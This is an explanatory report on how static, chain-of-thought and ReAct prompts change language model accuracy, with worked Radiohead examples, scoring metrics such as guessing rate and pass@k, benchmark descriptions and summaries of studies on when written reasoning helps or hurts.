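# Chain-of-thought, ReAct and static prompts: how prompt structure affects the correctness of language models

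## The three kinds of prompt and how their answers are scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The prompt is the passage that a person or another program supplies at the start. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, which sets its internal numbers, called weights, and stores many facts in them. Researchers call these facts the model's parametric knowledge, as distinct from facts that it reads in the prompt or looks up. A model that answers closed-book, without documents or tools, has only its parametric knowledge to use.

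The layout of a prompt can change how often a model answers correctly, and this report covers three layouts. A static prompt, also called a direct or standard prompt, is a fixed text that asks for the answer without written reasoning or tool calls. A chain-of-thought prompt makes the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the ReAct prompt, which makes the model alternate between writing a thought, calling a tool such as a search engine, and receiving the tool's result, until it answers. The name joins "reasoning" and "acting". Any of the three can include exemplars, which are worked examples for the model to imitate.

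Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, use notation that shows the difference between static and chain-of-thought prompts. A prompt I(q) wraps a question q in instructions. The model returns a response y, drawn from the probability distribution p(y | I(q)), and a small program, extract(y), extracts the answer. Under a static prompt, y should contain only the answer, such as "1854". Under a chain-of-thought prompt, y is longer, such as "1856 minus 2 equals 1854", and the program has to find the answer at the end. A model may not follow its instructions, so Sprague and colleagues also measured where the answer appeared in each output to check that their static prompts produced it early.

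### One question, written out

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, illustrate two-step questions with this one: when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born? To answer it, one has to get from the band to Thom Yorke, whom the question doesn't name, and then from Yorke to his date of birth, 7 October 1968. As a static prompt it might look like this:

```
Reply with the date only.

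Question: When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?
Answer:
```

The model has to complete both steps while computing the first tokens of the date, because Yorke's name never appears in the text.

A chain-of-thought prompt with exemplars begins with a few solved questions, each with its reasoning. The two below are reworded from the six that Yao and colleagues wrote for their experiments.

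```
Question: Which magazine is older, Arthur's Magazine or First for Women?
Thought: Arthur's Magazine first came out in 1844 and First for Women
in 1989. 1844 is earlier, so the answer is Arthur's Magazine.
Answer: Arthur's Magazine

Question: Which president is Milhouse from The Simpsons named after?
Thought: Richard Nixon's middle name was Milhous, and the character
takes his name from it. So the answer is Richard Nixon.
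Answer: Richard Nixon

Question: When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?
Thought:
```

A typical continuation would be that Radiohead's singer and songwriter is Thom Yorke, that he was born on 7 October 1968, and that this date is the answer. Without the last line and the two "Thought" passages in the exemplars, this would be a static prompt with exemplars. A prompt with worked examples is therefore a chain-of-thought prompt only if the examples show the steps.

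The version without exemplars is much shorter:

```
Question: When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?
Let's think step by step. Put the date on a last line after "Answer:".
```

Here the model gets no example of a reasoning step, and the prompt requests a format only so that the extractor can find the answer. Sprague and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

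The ReAct prompt needs exemplars (or instructions) that show the tool calls too. One exemplar is enough to give the idea:

```
Question: Which magazine is older, Arthur's Magazine or First for Women?
Thought 1: I need the year each magazine began. Arthur's Magazine first.
Action 1: Search[Arthur's Magazine]
Observation 1: Arthur's Magazine was a Philadelphia literary periodical
that ran from 1844 to 1846.
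Thought 2: It began in 1844. Now the other one.
Action 2: Search[First for Women]
Observation 2: First for Women is an American magazine launched in 1989.
Thought 3: 1844 is earlier than 1989.
Action 3: Finish[Arthur's Magazine]

Question: When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?
Thought 1:
```

A successful run then continues along these lines, with the search results shortened:

```
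Thought 1: I need to find out who sings and writes songs for Radiohead,
then look up that person's date of birth.
Action 1: Search[Radiohead]
Observation 1: Radiohead are an English rock band. Thom Yorke is the
singer and main songwriter.
Thought 2: The person is Thom Yorke. I need his date of birth.
Action 2: Search[Thom Yorke]
Observation 2: Thom Yorke (born 7 October 1968) is an English musician.
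Thought 3: The answer is 7 October 1968.
Action 3: Finish[7 October 1968]
```

The model writes the thoughts and actions, and a program supplies the observations. Each time the model finishes an action line, the program stops it, runs the search, pastes the result into the text and lets the model continue. Without that stop, the model would write its own observation from what it learned in training instead of using the search result. Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions. Search returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or similar titles if there is no such page. Lookup returns the next sentence on that page that contains a given string, and finish submits the answer.

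### What each kind adds

Writing out steps gives the model more computation. A model does a limited amount of work for each token, so forty tokens of reasoning mean forty more passes through the network before it has to give the date. The steps also give the model text to build on. Once it has written "Thom Yorke", it only has to answer a one-step question about him. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested these two effects separately and found that both helped. One test replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, and another supplied only the recalled facts.

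Chain-of-thought can't add a fact that is in neither the weights nor the prompt. If the weights link Radiohead to the wrong singer, the written steps will probably name the wrong singer, and the model will base the date on that singer.

ReAct can add such a fact. Yao and Cao (2022), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, explain that a thought only updates the text the model is working from, while an action brings in information from outside it. Thoughts still matter for the search, since the model has to work out that it should look up "Thom Yorke" next.

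The three layouts nest, and the original experiment made use of this. Yao and colleagues wrote full ReAct exemplars by hand, then deleted the actions and observations to get their chain-of-thought prompt, and deleted the thoughts as well to get their static one. They also tried a version with actions and no thoughts. All four prompts therefore taught from the same solved questions, which removes one obvious way for such a comparison to go wrong. (The results were mixed, and a later section covers them.)

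### Other things that "static" means

Papers use the word "static" for quite different things. Yao and colleagues call chain-of-thought a "static black box", meaning that the model reasons only from its internal representations and can't react to anything outside. In this report, a chain-of-thought prompt is not static, even if its reasoning is closed off from outside information.

Engineers mostly use "static" to describe whole systems. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, where models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, where the model directs its own process and use of tools. A workflow might have one model call write an outline, code check the outline, and another call write the document. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) calls a method static if it fixes the structure of such a workflow before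 deployment, and dynamic if it chooses or revises some of the structure for each run. A static workflow can therefore have a chain-of-thought prompt at every step. The paper even counts automatic tuning of a chain-of-thought prompt as static optimization, as long as the steps around the prompt don't change. So a result that "dynamic beats static" may have nothing to do with whether the model reasons in writing.

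### Models that reason without being told to

The static prompt above is no longer a reliable way to get an answer without reasoning, as it was when ReAct came out in 2022. Developers now train reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before the answer whether or not the prompt asks for one. The instruction "Reply with the date only" applies to the text after the trace and may have no effect on the trace itself.

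To compare reasoning with no reasoning, an experimenter now needs a model whose reasoning can be turned off. Gekhman and colleagues used three such hybrid models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The comparison is clean because the weights, and hence the parametric knowledge, are identical in both conditions. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) instead varied the amount of reasoning in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They changed a "reasoning effort" level on models such as GPT-5 and a "thinking budget", counted in tokens, on models such as Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

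Some current models don't let users turn off the reasoning trace, which Anthropic calls thinking. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return an error when a request tries to disable thinking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 does too, though it has a separate setting that turns off the thinking it would do up front. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts the request at high effort or below. The restriction is fairly new, since users of the earlier Claude Opus 5 could still turn thinking off at high effort or below, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Anthropic also states that Fable 5.2 determines when to think and how much, so two questions under the same prompt may get very different amounts of reasoning.

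If someone runs a static prompt and a "think step by step" prompt on Fable 5.2 and finds no difference, the model may have reasoned in both runs, so the result is not evidence that reasoning is useless for the task. Readers need to know the reasoning setting to interpret a claim about chain-of-thought on a recent model.

### Right, wrong and declined

A prompt that "makes a model more correct" can do so by one measure and fail by another. Suppose a model answers 100 questions closed-book and the prompt allows it to say "I don't know". A grader, these days usually another language model with the reference answer in hand, sorts the responses into right (r), wrong (w) and declined (d). Three scores follow:

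- accuracy = r / (r + w + d), the share of all questions answered correctly
- hallucination ratio = w / (r + w + d), the share of all questions answered wrongly
- guessing rate = w / (w + d), the share answered wrongly among the questions the model did not get right

Here are two imaginary prompts on the same 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination ratio | Guessing rate |
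|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| Prompt B | 44 | 40 | 16 | 44% | 40% | 71% |

Prompt B scores higher on accuracy but worse on the other two measures. It led the model to attempt 24 more questions, which added 4 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong one loses x points, Prompt A scores 40 − 20x and Prompt B scores 44 − 40x, so B scores higher only when x is below 0.2. B is therefore the better prompt for a pub quiz, where x is zero, but clearly not for questions about drug doses.

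Accuracy sets x at zero, so tests that report only accuracy reward guessing. Some evaluators build a penalty into a single score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) sets x at 1 and reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100, where Prompt A would get 20 and Prompt B would get 4. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. F1 penalizes guessing more lightly and would give A 50% and B 48%, a much narrower gap.

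The hallucination ratio and the hallucination rate have different denominators, so figures for "hallucinations" can't be compared unless their denominators are known. Zhao and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions and call the result the hallucination ratio. Jackson and colleagues divide it by the number of questions the model failed to get right and call the result the hallucination rate, which is the guessing rate as defined above. Their grader also has a class for partly correct answers, which are included in the denominator. The same 20 wrong answers from Prompt A give a hallucination ratio of 20% and a hallucination rate of 33%.

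Real models vary as widely as the imaginary prompts do. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort and Grok 4 shared the top accuracy of 39%, but GPT-5 had a guessing rate of 81% and Grok 4 one of 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a guessing rate of 26%. On these figures, Haiku gave 16 right answers and about 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, while GPT-5 gave 39 right and about 49 wrong. Both models were right a little over 40% of the time when they answered, so Haiku's lower guessing rate didn't make its answers more trustworthy than GPT-5's. A low guessing rate means that a model often declines when it would otherwise be wrong, but the reliability of the answers it does give also depends on how much it knows.

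The instruction about declining can itself change these scores a lot. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer "only when you are sure" and otherwise to say "I don't know". They dropped this wording for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it led those two models to decline more than 80% of questions. Such an instruction can greatly lower the hallucination ratio without producing any more right answers.

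### Several tries at the same question

All of these scores use one response per question. But the software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

One could estimate it by drawing k answers and checking whether any is right, but the result would jump around from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number n of answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

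pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Say 2 of 10 sampled answers are right and k is 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 groups of three and C(8, 3) = 56 of them miss both right answers, so pass@3 = 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions. There is a tempting shortcut, which is to take the success rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − 0.8³. It gives 0.49, and Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased.

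A high pass@k doesn't guarantee that a user will get a correct answer, because somebody still has to pick it out of the k samples. Chen and colleagues describe the score as the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that has the tests in advance. One version of their code-writing model, Codex, solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with a single sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the unit tests to choose a sample, and 44.5% when they instead chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token.

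Tests can serve as the oracle for programs, but there is no oracle for Thom Yorke's date of birth short of looking it up. Gekhman and colleagues still use pass@k for factual questions, with up to 100 samples, because they want to find out whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. Pass@k is reasonable for that purpose, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a prompt that gets one try.

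### Three benchmarks

Three sets of questions come up repeatedly in this field, and they test different things.

SimpleQA Verified tests the recall of single facts. Haas and colleagues built it by selecting 1,000 of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024. The questions are deliberately obscure, such as which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree or what the longitude of Lilongwe is. SimpleQA had some wrong reference answers and many repetitive questions, including 119 about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates, checked the answers against sources and gave numerical answers an acceptable range. When choosing between similar questions, they favored those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed, so the set is harder than a random sample. Models answer without tools.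 Only 7.3% of the questions need more than one step, so the benchmark tests whether written reasoning helps with questions that require little of it.

HotpotQA, the source of the Radiohead question, tests whether a model can combine facts. Yang and colleagues collected about 113,000 questions by showing crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia passages and asking for questions that need both. Many require identifying something the question doesn't name, such as Yorke in the Radiohead question. Others compare two things, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. But in a sample of 100 questions that Yang and colleagues checked by hand, 6 needed only one of the passages and 2 had no answer. They either supplied passages with the question or had the system find them, whereas Yao and colleagues gave the model only the question.

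The usual score on HotpotQA is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing. HotpotQA also has an F1 score, which measures the overlap in words between the two answers and is unrelated to the F1 of SimpleQA Verified. Neither score distinguishes a wrong answer from a declined one, so readers can't tell from HotpotQA results, as normally reported, whether a prompt has merely made the model guess more.

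*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) tests how well models check claims. Annotators turned sentences from Wikipedia into 185,445 short claims, altering many by negating them, swapping one name for another or making them more general or more specific. Other annotators then marked each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". One supported claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. Checking it takes one page to place the riots in Los Angeles County and another to show that this county is the most populous. The right label sometimes depends on the annotators' rules. For example, they learned to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info" even when given a sentence that calls her Colombian, because a person can hold two citizenships.

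"Not enough info" is one of the three possible answers on FEVER, so it is scored as right or wrong like the others, not as a refusal to answer. The test set has equal numbers of each label, so blind guessing gets about 33%, and FEVER accuracies should be compared with that baseline. Under pass@k, the baseline rises quickly with k. Three independent blind guesses at a claim include the right label about 70% of the time.

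## Which tasks gain from step-by-step prompts

Writing out intermediate steps raises a model's accuracy a great deal on problems that need calculation or formal logic, and much less on most others. The gain also depends on the model. In 2022, models usually wrote out their reasoning only if the prompt led them to, so adding a few words to the prompt could triple a model's score. Most current models reason in writing without being told to, so adding the same words now has little effect on accuracy.

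### The 2022 results

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave each model a few example problems, eight for most of the arithmetic tests, with either the working or only the answers. One test, GSM8K, is a set of school word problems that take several steps. The largest model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of them with the static prompt and 56.9% with the chain-of-thought prompt. A version of GPT-3 trained on such problems, with a second model to check its solutions, had set the previous record of 55%.

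PaLM's gains on other tests ranged from more than 50 points to none at all:

| Test | What it asks for | Static | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Word problems with several steps | 42.2% | 94.7% |
| GSM8K | Harder word problems with several steps | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Sports Understanding | Whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 80.5% | 95.4% |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water | 68.6% | 77.8% |
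| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge, multiple choice | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| SingleOp | Word problems with one step | 94.1% | 94.1% |

MultiArith and SingleOp come from the same collection of word problems, but SingleOp problems take only one step. They have no intermediate steps to write out, and PaLM already solved nearly all of them without step-by-step prompts.

Small models mostly got worse with step-by-step prompts. An 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, another Google model, fell from 3.2% to 1.6% on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues found that models of this size wrote fluent steps that didn't follow from one another. A smaller model has since improved, at least on arithmetic. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model with 2.5 billion parameters, describes a 40-question test in which three worked examples raised the score on arithmetic word problems from 3 to 11 out of 12. The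 total rose only from 14 to 17, so the score on the other 28 questions must have fallen from 11 to 6. The overall gain was not statistically significant.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether the steps themselves mattered. They had the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed. This scored 6.4% on GSM8K, against 6.5% for the static prompt and 14.3% for written steps. Putting the reasoning after the answer scored 6.1%. So on these problems the model needed to have the intermediate results in its text before it answered. (Gekhman and colleagues later found that filler text did help newer models recall facts, so the result with dots may not hold for every model or task.)

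In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed that step-by-step prompts can improve accuracy without exemplars. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, then fed the whole text, including the model's response, back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get the final answer. With this method, one version of GPT-3 solved 78.7% of the MultiArith problems instead of 17.7%, and 40.7% of the GSM8K problems instead of 10.4%. On MultiArith, the model scored 33.8% with eight exemplars that lacked reasoning and 93.0% with eight that included it.

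The step-by-step phrase did not help with commonsense questions, and the score on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question the model got wrong was where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model wrote that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it chose "house". The expected answer was "child's room", which the static prompt had produced.

Kojima and colleagues also report a jump on StrategyQA from 12.7% to 54.8%, but this comes from how they collected the answers. The questions are yes-or-no, so 12.7% is far below chance, and the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. When they collected answers with the plainer phrase "The answer is", the static prompt scored 54.3% and the chain-of-thought prompt 52.3%. A very low static score is therefore worth checking before crediting the difference to reasoning.

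### Results across many tasks

Sprague and colleagues reviewed 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with static ones, together containing 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without.

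Sprague and colleagues don't count that last difference as a success, because chain-of-thought uses more computation than the static prompt. A fair comparison would use the same amount of computation on static prompts, for instance by asking each question in several ways and combining the answers. This could plausibly close the 0.7-point gap. It is less likely to match the gains on arithmetic, because a vote among static answers only helps if the right answer is the most common one, and PaLM solved fewer than one in five GSM8K problems with a static prompt.

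Published comparisons may also favor prompts that worked. Sprague and colleagues' own tests, on 14 models and 20 datasets, avoided this problem and found a similar pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder problems. There was little or no gain on commonsense questions, language understanding or reading comprehension. There was no overall improvement even on MuSiQue, which, like HotpotQA, requires the model to combine several facts.

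Thirteen of the datasets tested knowledge, commonsense or looser verbal reasoning, giving 182 dataset-model pairs. After a correction for the number of tests, 59 of these pairs showed a significant gain, including 26 on MMLU or its harder successor MMLU Pro, two exams that mix many subjects. Sprague and colleagues separated out the exam questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Up to 95% of the total gain on MMLU came from that group. This marker is crude and only fully known after the model has answered, but one can usually guess beforehand whether a question will lead to an equation.

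The exceptions included StrategyQA, where ten of the 14 models gained, and MuSR, where six did. MuSR includes murder mysteries that the model has to solve by comparing motives, means and opportunities. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit et al., 2024), an earlier study, found a larger benefit on knowledge questions for one strong model, GPT-4. It tested six models on 198 questions about commonsense, science and medicine, and scored agreement with the right answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 rose from 0.71 to 0.80 with "Let's think step by step", and to 0.83 with the best of nine reasoning prompts. The average over all six models rose only from 0.49 to 0.51 and 0.53 respectively. With so few questions, GPT-4's gain from the standard phrase is within the margin of error, and the best of nine prompts will look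 good partly by luck.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

To explain why calculation gains so much more than other reasoning, Sprague and colleagues separated problem solving into planning and execution. In one GSM8K question, Courtney counts 48 people at an event, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. Planning means turning the story into the equation 1.2x = 48, and execution means solving it to get 40.

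Sprague and colleagues had models first write a plan, as a Python program for mathematics or a set of formulas for logic. The model then stated the answer immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or handed the plan to software that could run it. For many models and datasets, answering immediately after the plan gave only a small part of the gain from chain-of-thought. Most of the gain appeared when the model also worked through the plan in writing. Handing the plan to software usually scored higher still, which is why the researchers call chain-of-thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to such software.

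Some questions take several steps but gain little from step-by-step prompts because each step is easy. To decide whether a pear sinks in water, for example, a model needs the densities of both. It can then compare the two numbers without writing anything down.

### Models that reason anyway

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested the step-by-step instruction on eight more recent models, three of them reasoning models. Each model answered each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry, 25 times with each prompt. The static prompt told the model to answer "without any explanation or thinking", and the other told it to think step by step.

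Step-by-step prompts generally raised average accuracy for the five models without built-in reasoning. The gain was 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, which was not significant. Accuracy hardly changed for the reasoning models. It rose 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right on all 25 tries, and the instruction often lowered this count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1%, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The other three models without built-in reasoning did worse, with Gemini 1.5 Pro dropping 17.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, dropped 13.1%.

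Step-by-step prompts can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of questions it gets right on every try. Suppose a model answers two questions 25 times each. With a static prompt, it gets one right every time and the other wrong every time, so its average is 50%. With written steps, it might get the first right 24 times and the second 15 times. The average rises to 78%, but the model no longer gets either question right every time. Even rare errors can greatly reduce the number of questions it always gets right. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each try, it gets all 25 tries right with probability p²⁵, which is only 0.60 when p is 0.98.

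Longer answers probably cause more of these slips because they involve more random choices. A static answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, and if the model gives that letter nearly all the probability, almost every try produces the same answer. A written solution contains hundreds of tokens, and an unlucky one early on can make the rest go wrong. The average is a suitable measure for someone who asks a question once, but the stricter count matters more to someone building a system that must never fail on easy cases.

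The instruction also slowed responses by 35% to 600%, or about 5 to 15 seconds, in the models without built-in reasoning. In the reasoning models, it slowed them by 20% to 80%, or 10 to 20 seconds, with almost no gain.

All these gains are relative to a prompt that forbids reasoning. Meincke and colleagues also tried the questions with no added instruction, and found that many models then wrote out some steps unasked. For those models, a request to think step by step made little difference. *Answer First, Reason Later*, a study of a diffusion language model, shows how large the effect of the baseline can be. Such a model doesn't have to write from left to right and can fill in later words first. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports its accuracy on 247 GSM8K questions with three prompts, under three rules for the order in which it fills in words:

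| Prompt | Any order | Gated order | Block by block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer, no reasoning | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| End with the answer in a set format | 77.7% | 84.6% | 84.2% |
| Think step by step, then the same format | 72.9% | 87.4% | 85.4% |

The middle prompt doesn't mention reasoning, yet 96.4% of the responses checked contained it. Forbidding the model to reason lowered the score by more than 30 points, while telling it to reason changed the score by between −5 and +3 points. Someone who compared only the first and last prompts would have attributed the whole difference to the phrase "think step by step".

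More detailed instructions may improve a model's written reasoning without improving its answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had nine models plan experiments to identify which of several mechanisms was at work, with and without an explicit four-step procedure. With the procedure, all nine models scored higher on the quality of their written predictions, but the results were too uncertain to show whether accuracy improved.

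*Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models with thinking turned off and found that an ordinary step-by-step instruction could still bring back written reasoning. The off switch suppressed reasoning best on yes-or-no questions, and less well as the range of possible answers widened.

Built-in reasoning seems to help most on the same kinds of task that step-by-step prompts helped. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on the American law school admission test with thinking on and off. On the larger of its two question sets, thinking added 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Opus 4. Opus 4 gained 3.9 points on logical reasoning questions but only 0.2 on reading comprehension. Both models scored above 95% with thinking on, so GPT-5's 3.4-point gain removed about half of the errors it made without thinking.

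### Tasks that written steps make worse

Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they put their thinking into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on six of these tasks. In one, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules about which letter may come after which. It then had to say whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the new strings did, and the others had one letter changed.

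GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time with a static prompt and 64.4% with chain-of-thought, where guessing would get 50%. Six of the other seven models tested with both prompts also did worse with chain-of-thought, though some lost only about 2 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. The paper's best-known figure is a drop of 36.3 points, from 94.0% for GPT-4o to 57.7% for the reasoning model o1-preview. That comparison is weaker evidence because the two models may differ in much more than whether they reason.

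In another task, vision models had to find a person's face among five candidates who all had the same hair, eye color and other described features. All six models did worse with chain-of-thought. The differences that could identify the person were hard to put into words, so a written description helped little. With chain-of-thought, models also took up to 331% more rounds to learn labels that had exceptions to an obvious rule, possibly because they kept returning to the rule in their written reasoning.

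Step-by-step prompts don't always hurt models on tasks where deliberation hurts people. People can lose track when they deliberate over a choice with many features, but a model has all the features in its prompt, and writing out steps helped it choose. In the final 2025 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues describe the effects on the three remaining tasks as mixed. Human performance is therefore useful for choosing which tasks to check, but it is a poor predictor of the result.

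Newer reasoning models also lose accuracy on some tasks when they reason step by step. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on the individual characters of a text. With four exemplars in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% with thinking off and 88.6% with it on. The model could already do these tasks almost perfectly, so reasoning could improve little and had many chances to introduce an error. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means, but hurt on some trick questions where the model's first answer would have been right.

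*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with more failures on questions about what other people believe. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that the length itself causes some of them, although hard questions could also lead to both longer reasoning and more failures. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning trace up to a point and then falls.

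A chain-of-thought prompt that lowers accuracy on one test may raise it on a similar one. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports how accurately Llama 3.1 forecast which research ideas would succeed. On one set of ideas, a chain-of-thought instruction lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%. On a second set, its accuracy rose from 12.8% without reasoning to 36.3% with it.

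### When to add the instruction

"Think step by step" is worth adding to a prompt when the model would not otherwise reason and the answer depends on a calculation or a chain of deductions that a person would want to do on paper. Sending the question with only a format for the final answer shows whether the model already writes out steps or uses thinking tokens. If it does, the prompt doesn't need the instruction. On a hard problem, trying a higher effort setting makes more sense than rewording the request.

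For commonsense questions, reading comprehension and matching by appearance, it is better to start without a step-by-step instruction and add one only if it raises the score on a sample of your own questions. If the answers need to be consistent, it helps to run each sample question several times. For calculations, "reply with the answer only" is best avoided on a model that doesn't reason before it replies, since it can lower accuracy by far more than a step-by-step instruction would raise it. Asking for the answer on the last line instead leaves room for the working. Recall of single facts needs its own test, because reasoning can help even when there is nothing to calculate.

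## What written reasoning does to the recall of facts

Turning reasoning on helps models recall facts, though it isn't obvious why. A question about a single fact, such as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, has no steps to work out, and the model's weights either link her name to 2018 or they don't. Making the reasoning longer usually adds little and often leads to more wrong answers.

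### Reasoning on and off

Gekhman and colleagues asked three models the same questions with reasoning on and off. They used SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset whose questions follow fixed templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" and "Who is [X] married to?". Each model answered every question up to 100 times in each mode.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets. It also improved ordinary accuracy, and the gap between results with and without reasoning often grew with the number of samples. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k.

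The gap at high k is the more surprising result, because it implies that reasoning produced right answers that the model almost never gives directly. If reasoning had only made the model more consistent, so that a right answer it gave 30% of the time now came up 60% of the time, accuracy would still have risen. But 100 direct answers would almost certainly have included the right one too, and the two curves would have met.

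Questions that SimpleQA Verified labels as needing reasoning or several steps gained no more from written reasoning than the others did, which suggests that the gain does not come from working through hidden steps in the questions. That group was small, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones, which suggests that stronger models already recall more of what they know when they answer directly.

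### Extra computation before the answer

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered by replacing each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The model was more accurate with this filler than with reasoning off, scoring 26.2% rather than 20.6% on SimpleQA Verified and 55.4% rather than 45.7% on EntityQuestions.

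The model might simply work better in reasoning mode, perhaps because it saw more of that mode in training. To control for this, Gekhman and colleagues also ran it in reasoning mode with a single "Let me think." The long filler did better than the short one, and they differed only in length, so the extra passes through the network must have helped.

One example is Pennington's year. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it restated the question, planned a web search it couldn't run, and answered 2018. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but gave a wrong answer with the single phrase.

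The row of dots that Wei and colleagues tried on arithmetic in 2022 had no such effect. Their model was not trained to write long traces, and that training may teach newer models to use the extra passes. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew only until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined steadily up to 16,000.

The model averaged 27.9% with its own traces on 975 of the 1,000 SimpleQA Verified questions, compared with 26.2% with filler. Extra computation therefore seems to account for most of the benefit when the model gets one try. With many samples, filler of any length did worse than real reasoning, so the content of the traces must matter too.

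### Related facts as a prompt to memory

Traces for these questions mostly list possible answers, state related facts or describe a search, and rarely contain a chain of deductions. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts were what helped the model recall the answer. In people, thinking of one thing makes related things easier to remember, which psychologists call priming.

One experiment tested the effect of the facts in each reasoning trace by extracting them and giving them to the model as background, with reasoning off. Facts were first removed if they were already stated in the question, or if they gave away the correct answer or the answer the model had chosen. The remaining facts produced most of the pass@k gain seen with reasoning, and they clearly beat meaningless text of the same length.

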